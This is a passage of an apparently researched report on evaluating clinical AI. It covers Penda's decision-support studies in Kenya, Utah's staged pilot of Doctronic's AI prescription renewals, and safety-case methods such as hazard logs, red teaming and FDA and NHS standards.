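Physicians found more errors in red visits in three of the four categories, but for investigations the colour did not predict whether they found an error. They found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. Some of those findings must reflect inconsistent rating, since two physicians agreed only slightly more often than chance, but a green result is clearly weak evidence that the treatment was right.

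### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues used the rollout to compare the two groups of officers. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Nearly all the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

Penda had randomly assigned officers within each of 15 clinics, and after some left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page gives the larger group as 20,859, so someone probably transposed two digits. The error does not affect the results.

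The 108 physicians who rated the random sample of 5,666 visits did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about a tool. The headline results come from the main study period, 1 March to 18 April 2025.

| | Reduction in errors, induction period | Reduction in errors, main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
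| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. They plausibly credit the coaching for much of the improvement after February, but the software had also become faster and the officers had gained practice, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

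Penda's staff called patients eight days after their visit and reached about 39% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but this finding depends on staff noticing and reporting problems. Two of the reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group after the model had logged several red alerts that shadow mode hid from the officer. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group during the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. Shadow mode makes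 a clean comparison possible, but studies that use it need to decide beforehand how to handle hidden alerts about patients in immediate danger.

### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial of the second version's effect on patient outcomes. The trial was more independent of OpenAI. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that the Gates Foundation funded it and that PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors, including Korom, hold stock options in Penda.

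The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with about 1% of them. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event.

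Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure (failures per non-failure) were lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit or rule out a small harm.

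### How adjustment can reverse a result

The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the AI group will look worse in the totals.

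An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Total | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with it because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's statistical model did this by using a separate baseline rate for each clinic. It also used one for each officer, so that a few officers with many failures would not dominate the result.

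Adjusting for clinics is sound, and it was the researchers' main analysis. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool works. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is less convincing than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates were bound to be similar.

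News coverage gave different impressions depending on which figure it used. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The 2025 rollout took place in nearly all the same clinics and ended four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Officers in the two groups worked alongside one another. Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its officers in the earlier study.

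### Better notes, and alerts that officers only partly followed

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). All three differences were far larger than chance would explain. They support the main finding of the 2025 study, which had different raters and a different funder.

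In a separate review of 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. It judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Her account is compatible with the panel's ratings, because safe advice is not always needed. The review covered only red alerts, so it could not detect errors that the tool passed as green.

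The panel judged the officers' responses to these alerts unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed it in full or, more probably, in part. A count of how many officers changed something after an alert would therefore miss most of the unjustified responses. Some officers may have had reasons that the notes did not contain. In a survey during the 2025 study, one officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

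### Judging care from notes that the tool improves

Physicians in both studies judged the quality of care from written notes, and the tool prompts officers to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. In the trial, officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. If an officer adds "no neck stiffness" after an alert, a rater can't tell whether the alert led the officer to examine the patient's neck or only to record an earlier examination. Hiding the officer's group from the raters does not solve this, because the notes differ. The largest reduction in 2025 was in history-taking errors, the category that depends most on what officers write down.

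Better writing alone is less likely to improve prescriptions and test orders, and the physicians in 2025 did find fewer wrong medicines in the AI group. The trial's narrower checks on such decisions were less encouraging. Among feverish patients, officers made the correct decision about antibiotics in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without. Among the adults assessed, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without. Both differences could be due to chance, and the antibiotic check covered only 315 patients.

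Antibiotic spending, a measure that does not depend on a rater, was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, compared with 4 cents for running the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. A more direct test of the care would be to record a random sample of consultations, with patients' consent, and have physicians compare each recording with the notes.

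### Fewer errors without measurably better outcomes

Even if the notes reflect real improvements in care, patients' outcomes may barely change. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the Birmingham announcement that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. A patient with a cold will usually recover whether or not the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

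Measuring outcomes over two weeks can also miss important benefits. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed the defect and the cold had cleared up within 14 days, a trial would probably have recorded the visit as a success.

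Judging care by what patients do afterwards can make worse treatment look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they wanted.

Together, the two studies suggest roughly how small the effect on outcomes might be. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits in 2025, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 12.7% reduction in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or two to three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

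For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The trial's planners multiplied their figure by 1.5 to allow for clustering by officer. The totals for both groups below include this allowance but not the patients added to replace those lost to follow-up.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed |
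|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 7,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 139,000 |

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. NPR does not report what size of difference he meant, so the exact match with the last row may be a coincidence. The paper mentions simulations by outside academics in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. The middle row roughly matches the trial's own adjusted estimate, so a much smaller trial could confirm that effect if it is real.

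The researchers decided not to extend the trial because enrolling 139,000 patients at the same rate would have taken more than three years, and GPT-4o would have been obsolete long before then. Penda's clinics see that many patients in about four months, so a trial that relied on routine records could finish much sooner. But it would need a better way to track patients' outcomes, because Penda's routine follow-up calls in 2025 reached fewer than two in five patients.

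## A staged release: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Penda's researchers decided against extending their trial because the model would have been obsolete before the trial ended. Regulators in Utah chose a quicker test for Doctronic, the start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. Physicians check a set number of renewals, and if the results are good, the AI continues with less supervision. The first results suggest that physicians usually agree with the AI. But those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the number of checks is too small to rule out rare, serious errors.

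### The three phases

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company if the agency responsible for those rules agrees. The office signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The published text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), allows the AI to authorise renewals for 12 months.

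A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. It must escalate complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

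| Phase in the signed agreement | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole service, but in January Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The state later adopted a similar rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now becomes eligible for phase two after 250 prescriptions within that group, though the office must still approve the move.

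Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, whereas the signed agreement requires physicians to review renewals for all 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would mean about 100 reviews.

The agreement lists three measures for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often its decisions match physicians', and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of them. A high approval rate is weak evidence of safety, because a system can raise it by escalating fewer requests.

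Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report with the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report includes complaints and excerpts from a random sample of interactions. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company.

### Which drugs the AI can renew

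The original list had 192 medicines in nine classes, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It left out controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says it also left out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful because, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out, the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, which both need blood tests for safe use.

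In the memorandum, dated 6 May, the office proposed tighter rules for several drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns:

- remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms
- ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, and require current laboratory results and regular physician visits
- never automatically renew short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone
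- require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets.

### The 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%.

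The AI and the clinician therefore disagreed on the diagnosis in 95 cases but on the treatment in only four. In at least 91 cases, their diagnoses differed but their treatment plans were compatible. That can happen when several minor illnesses are all treated with rest and fluids, but it also suggests the test for alignment was lenient.

Even a strict 99.2% would be weak evidence about renewals. Urgent care usually involves a new, short-lived problem that the patient can describe. A renewal depends on whether anything, such as kidney function, has changed since the last prescription, and the patient may not know. In its memorandum, the state similarly describes long-term treatment as the setting where past records matter most. The study is evidence that the AI can hold a competent medical conversation, but it did not test whether the AI detects when a drug the patient already takes has become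 unsafe.

### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. This table converts the percentages to cases per 1,000.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or escalation | Total |
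|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **AI escalated** | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| **Total** | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement was about 85%, with a kappa of about 0.61. This kappa is much higher than the one between two physicians in Nairobi, but the Utah physicians were reviewing the AI's recommendation rather than answering independently. The AI escalated 75% of the 258 cases that physicians thought needed more attention.

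When the first physician did not approve a renewal, usually because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed it. In most of these cases, the second physician thought the AI had gathered enough information. Overall, 97% of the renewals the AI recommended were approved by the first or second physician. According to Fierce Healthcare, the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

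The second review changed the standard for agreement to one approval out of two. Only disputed renewals received a second review, so it could raise the agreement figure but not lower it. Both physicians objected to 3% of renewals. If the second physicians, like the first, would have objected to 9% of all renewals, each would have objected alone to 6%, and both would have approved only 85%. The same judgements could then give an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, the first one, or either.

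The figures imply that the second physician upheld about a third of the first's objections. The share would have been about 9% if physicians had objected at random, so the objections were not purely random.

Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is plausible, since two physicians would agree on 88% of renewals in the calculation above. But physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and both physicians could make the same mistake.

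In its data sheet on these results, which TechTarget quotes, the state welcomed the AI's excess caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the earlier reviews will be weaker evidence about the new version.

### The figures from October, and the phase reached

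Later figures show that the pilot is small. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a Utah public radio station, published on 22 October. From January to September, the service received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter at most. The earlier 72% probably has a different denominator. Many patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list, or given up before the AI made a recommendation.

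In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. If these were among the fewer than 600, they made up at least 2% of them. They may not have been dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". The company has reported no adverse events. By the rule of three, even 600 renewals without an adverse event would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.5%, assuming Doctronic heard about every event.

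The state has started an independent review, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. This is an improvement because the company's physicians take no part in the judgement. The review would be even more informative if the volunteers checked a random sample of approved renewals against patients' full medical records, without first seeing the AI's decision.

Phase one is the latest phase on public record. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that physicians still reviewed every refill and that Doctronic expected to switch to full automation soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state. Published accounts up to late November mention neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

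The new threshold may have delayed that move. The original rule required only 250 cases across all drugs. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by September.

### Objections from physicians, and the state's replies

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

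The next day, the state refused to halt the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a physician checked every renewal in phase one. The department also described the board's concerns as "rooted in misperceptions" and said that the law did not require consultation, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, although clinicians who sign off AI drafts often miss errors. It answers the board's main argument less well, because that argument applies most strongly once renewals go out before a physician sees them. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

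The most serious technical objection is that the system lacks some of the patient's records. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may also show laboratory results, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a telehealth appointment first. It decided instead to recommend that Doctronic encourage these steps and record why patients decline. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. Missed medication also causes harm, and pharmacists in Utah can already issue emergency refills without a full record.

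These are good reasons not to demand perfect information. Officials also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but in the same memorandum they proposed laboratory checks for some drugs still on it. The case for a strict requirement is much stronger for those drugs than for the rest of the list.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the licensing board in June. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supported them. It also said the evaluation should check whether the AI misses important problems or works less well for some groups of patients. The state's current policy partly meets the college's demands, since the office must approve each move to phase two and has commissioned outside review,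 but the office has not published a pass mark for Doctronic.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot's design in March in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. She objected that the pilot had launched on thin evidence, that there was no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings, and that the terms of service disclaimed liability. She also warned that patients could miss the check-ups that expiring prescriptions prompt.

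In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), released in January, the state promised to publish findings, and it has since published summaries. The independent review came after Mello's criticism, and she now appears on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. In May, the office also proposed deleting a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". For claims over renewals, it proposed lifting a damages cap of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

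In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she calls most of the drugs on the list low risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. There are signs of this already. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs, and in October another company, Nolla Health, began offering AI-generated prescriptions for acne in Utah without an earlier prescription from a doctor.

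### What 250 or 1,000 clean reviews would rule out

If reviewers found no dangerous renewals in a random sample of 250, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous renewals at 1.2%. For a random sample of 1,000 with none found, the limit would be 0.3%. Combining all 1,250 reviews would lower it to 0.24%, provided the system did not change between phases.

The next table shows how often an unsafe system would pass if the state required a completely clean record.

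| True rate of dangerous renewals | Chance that 250 reviews are clean | Chance that 1,000 reviews are clean | Dangerous renewals per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Below 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 10 |

The first phase is therefore good at revealing common faults but poor at revealing a danger that arises once in 1,000 renewals. The second phase detects such rare dangers better, but by then the patient may have taken the drug before a physician reads the case. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous renewal, which they cannot do if the crucial fact is missing from the file.

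Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on the drug. Wrongly renewing cetirizine, a hay fever drug, will rarely do much harm, but wrongly renewing apixaban could contribute to a fatal bleed. Counting each group of medicines separately helps only if the drugs in a group carry similar risks. If the groups follow the nine classes in the agreement, cetirizine is in the same group as prednisone. A group could pass after 250 renewals that were nearly all for its safest drugs.

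Phase three would add little evidence at the present scale. The programme handled fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain about three to seven cases each month. If 1% of renewals were dangerous, reviewers would need more than a year on average to encounter one. A minimum number of reviews per month would work better than a fixed percentage, because a percentage that is unaffordable for a large insurer yields far too few reviews here.

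The pilot also has no comparison group. Officials argue that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, but they acknowledge that precise national data are limited. Expert reviewers could provide a comparison by applying the same criteria to a random sample of ordinary renewals in Utah. An AI error rate of 1% would be an improvement if the usual rate were 3%, but not if it were 0.1%.

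Utah's newer pilots match supervision to risk more closely. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives Nolla's review thresholds as 100 patients beforehand and 400 afterwards. Finding no errors in the first 100 would rule out only error rates above 3%, but the pilot is limited to eight topical acne treatments, whose most likely side effects include dryness and peeling. August AI plans to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, starting with lower-risk drugs and with third-party evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

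At the current pace, Doctronic may never gather enough evidence that its AI renews the riskiest drugs safely. Ruling out a dangerous-error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews with no dangerous errors. That would take nearly four years even if every renewal were for a blood thinner. It therefore makes more sense to keep requiring a physician's approval for the riskiest drugs and to relax that requirement first for the safest ones.

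## Safety assurance: how a programme differs from ad hoc testing

Deciding which drugs should still need a physician's approval requires examining what could go wrong with each drug, which an overall agreement rate can't show. Safety engineers make such decisions by listing the dangers, choosing measures to prevent them, and collecting evidence that the measures work. Ad hoc testing can find more dangers, but it can't show whether a preventive measure still works a year later.

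### From test results to a safety case

A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient. Teams keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its causes, the harm it could cause and the action taken. A risk control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

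A test result covers only the cases tested, so the developer needs a further argument to show that the live system is safe enough. Suppose reviewers find no dangerous errors in 1,000 stored cases. The developer must also show that live cases resemble the stored ones, that the reviewers would have recognised a dangerous error, and that the clinic will run the same version. Someone can then dispute one of these claims without rejecting the whole test.

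England's health service has used this approach since 2009, under two standards described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. A clinical safety officer oversees the work. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, that role can include running workshops to identify hazards and judging the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. Makers of medical devices follow a similar international standard, ISO 14971, which, according to NHS guidance, requires continuing records of risks, controls and residual risk.

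The conclusion of a safety case is usually conditional. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), written for a children's health record standard, identified seven hazards and judged the residual risk tolerable provided the listed controls were successfully implemented. A developer's tests can't establish that a particular hospital has implemented its controls, so England has a separate standard for the organisations that use the software.

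### One hazard worked through

In this invented example, an AI service renews a blood thinner that leaves the body partly through the kidneys. If a patient's kidney function falls, the drug can build up and cause bleeding. The hazard is that the service renews the usual dose anyway. Possible causes include a missing blood test, a result held by another hospital, an old result the model treats as current, and a patient who doesn't know anything has changed.

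The team chooses two controls. The first is ordinary program code, separate from the language model, which blocks the renewal unless the record contains a kidney result from the past six months that is above a set limit. For the second, the service asks about recent hospital stays, dehydration and new medicines, and escalates worrying answers to a physician. The team's estimates are per 100,000 requests.

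| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose kidney function is now too low for the dose | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients in that group who still get an automatic renewal | 2,000 | 50 |
| Serious bleeds that follow, at 1 per 100 unsafe renewals | 20 | 0.5 |

The figure of 50 assumes that 100 unsafe renewals get past the blood test rule, all in patients whose kidneys have worsened since the test, and that the questions stop half of these.

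To rate the risk, the team can use a matrix like the one in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which combines likelihood and consequence into a score from 1 to 5. Suppose the team classes a fatal bleed as "major", one bleed in 5,000 requests as "high" likelihood and one in 200,000 as "low". Reducing the rate from one in 5,000 to one in 200,000 cuts expected bleeds 40-fold but lowers the score only from 4 to 3, and a "medium" likelihood would also score 3. The matrix is useful for deciding which hazards to tackle first, but it is too coarse to measure improvement.

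Each estimate needs its own evidence, and the team decides in advance what would make it reconsider.

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of patients have kidney function too low for the dose | Laboratory records of the clinic's own patients | Older or sicker patients start using the service |
| The code blocks renewals without a recent, adequate result | Constructed records with missing, old and borderline results, rerun for every version | A laboratory changes its units, or one blocked renewal gets through |
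| Few patients have worsened since their last test | New blood tests for a random sample of approved renewals | The sample contains more unsafe renewals than expected |
| The questions catch half of those patients | Comparison of their answers with the new tests | New wording, a new language or a new model |
| One unsafe renewal in 100 leads to a serious bleed | Published studies and follow-up through hospital records | More bleeds than expected, or new dosing guidance |

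The third claim is the hardest to support. A physician who checks the file sees the same outdated blood test result as the software, so sign-off does little to prevent unsafe renewals based on it. New blood tests would reveal these cases, but showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals are unsafe would take about 3,000 tests with no unsafe renewals. By the team's estimate, a sample that size would contain one or two unsafe renewals.

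The fourth claim is probably too optimistic. Patients whose kidneys have worsened without symptoms will tend to answer no to every question. If the questions caught only one in ten of these patients, there would be 90 unsafe renewals instead of 50.

The controls also create a hazard, because requests without a recent test go to a physician, and a patient who runs out of the drug while waiting could have a stroke. That risk needs its own entry in the log, perhaps with same-day review as the control. If the clinic can't provide same-day review or obtain enough new blood tests, the team may have to conclude that the service shouldn't renew this drug.

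### Seven differences from ad hoc testing

| | Ad hoc testing | Evaluation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "It seems to work" | For example, fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals are unsafe in adults taking the listed drugs |
| Cases | Whatever is at hand | A random sample from a defined population |
| Failure criteria | Decided after seeing the output | Definitions and a pass mark fixed beforehand |
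| Reviewers | Often the people who built the system | Clinicians with no stake in the result |
| System version | Often unrecorded | Model, prompt, settings and data sources recorded for every case |
| Stopping | Depends on who is worried | Written limits and a named person who must act |
| After release | Testing ends, or resumes after a complaint | Sampling continues, with a new evaluation after each change |

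Real arrangements often have only some of these features. Utah's pilot has defined stages, but its signed agreement set no pass mark. Hippocratic AI collected hundreds of thousands of test calls, but its own staff decided which flagged errors counted. Its conflicting scores for what appears to be one version show why each result needs a record of the exact version tested.

Defining failure before the test matters most when the results are disappointing. Once reviewers have seen 13 disputed renewals, someone can probably find a reason to call each one minor. A definition written in advance makes that harder, and an independent reviewer has less incentive to do it.

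### What unplanned testing can find

A planned sample mainly measures the failures that reviewers have been told to look for. Open-ended testing can reveal others. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for instance by photographing someone else's medicine label or insisting that a missing blood test was normal.

Ordinary users find unexpected faults too. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, where several of them work. One clinician reported that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Clinicians reviewing test cases found that it had also treated a clinician's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history. After complaints about misattribution, the company rewrote the instructions on identifying speakers and switched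 speech recognition services.

These discoveries were valuable, but they don't provide an error rate. Eight of the 107 feedback entries concerned misattributed speech, and nobody knows how many other notes had the same fault. The share of entries reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. The company attributes this to its fixes and may be right, but the percentages are shares of feedback entries, not of notes. The December percentages are consistent with only 20 entries that month, and users sometimes stop reporting a fault once they get used to it.

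Red teaming can't measure how often a fault occurs in live use. If testers make a system fail in 12 of 200 attempts, the 6% failure rate depends on their skill and persistence. Patients might trigger the fault far less often, or more often if it depends on a common phrase. The team can add the fault to the hazard log, define it, and then check a random sample of live cases to estimate how often it occurs.

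### What official bodies ask for

The current versions of England's two standards date from 2018. Health bodies must "have regard" to them, a weaker duty than full compliance. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stricter duties, including for software suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future revisions. Its 2025 focus groups identified AI governance as a gap in the standards and said monitoring after release needed to be stronger. A public consultation on changes ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

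Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) includes the criticism that the standards suit predictable software with fixed logic. This criticism applies more strongly to the tests than to the hazard log. A team can log the hazard that a language model gives different answers to the same question, but this variation makes passing a test once much weaker evidence that the model will pass it again.

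The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how the company will test them, and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan works well for changes the company can specify, such as retraining a model on images from a new scanner. It is harder to use when a supplier replaces a general-purpose language model, because the device maker may not be able to predict what will change.

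The FDA has been less specific about monitoring. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledges that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict behaviour in changing conditions. The document requests information on what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies respond when performance declines. It is not guidance and sets no requirements. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, describes a broader shift at the agency from a proposed special pathway for adaptive algorithms to recommendations covering a product's whole life.

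Many clinical AI decisions fall outside device regulation. US law's definition of a device excludes administrative software, such as software that processes claims or determines eligibility for health benefits. An insurer's authorisation software will therefore usually fall under insurance law instead. The definition also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. This second exclusion relies on clinicians to catch errors, but the experiments with planted errors suggest they often miss them. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

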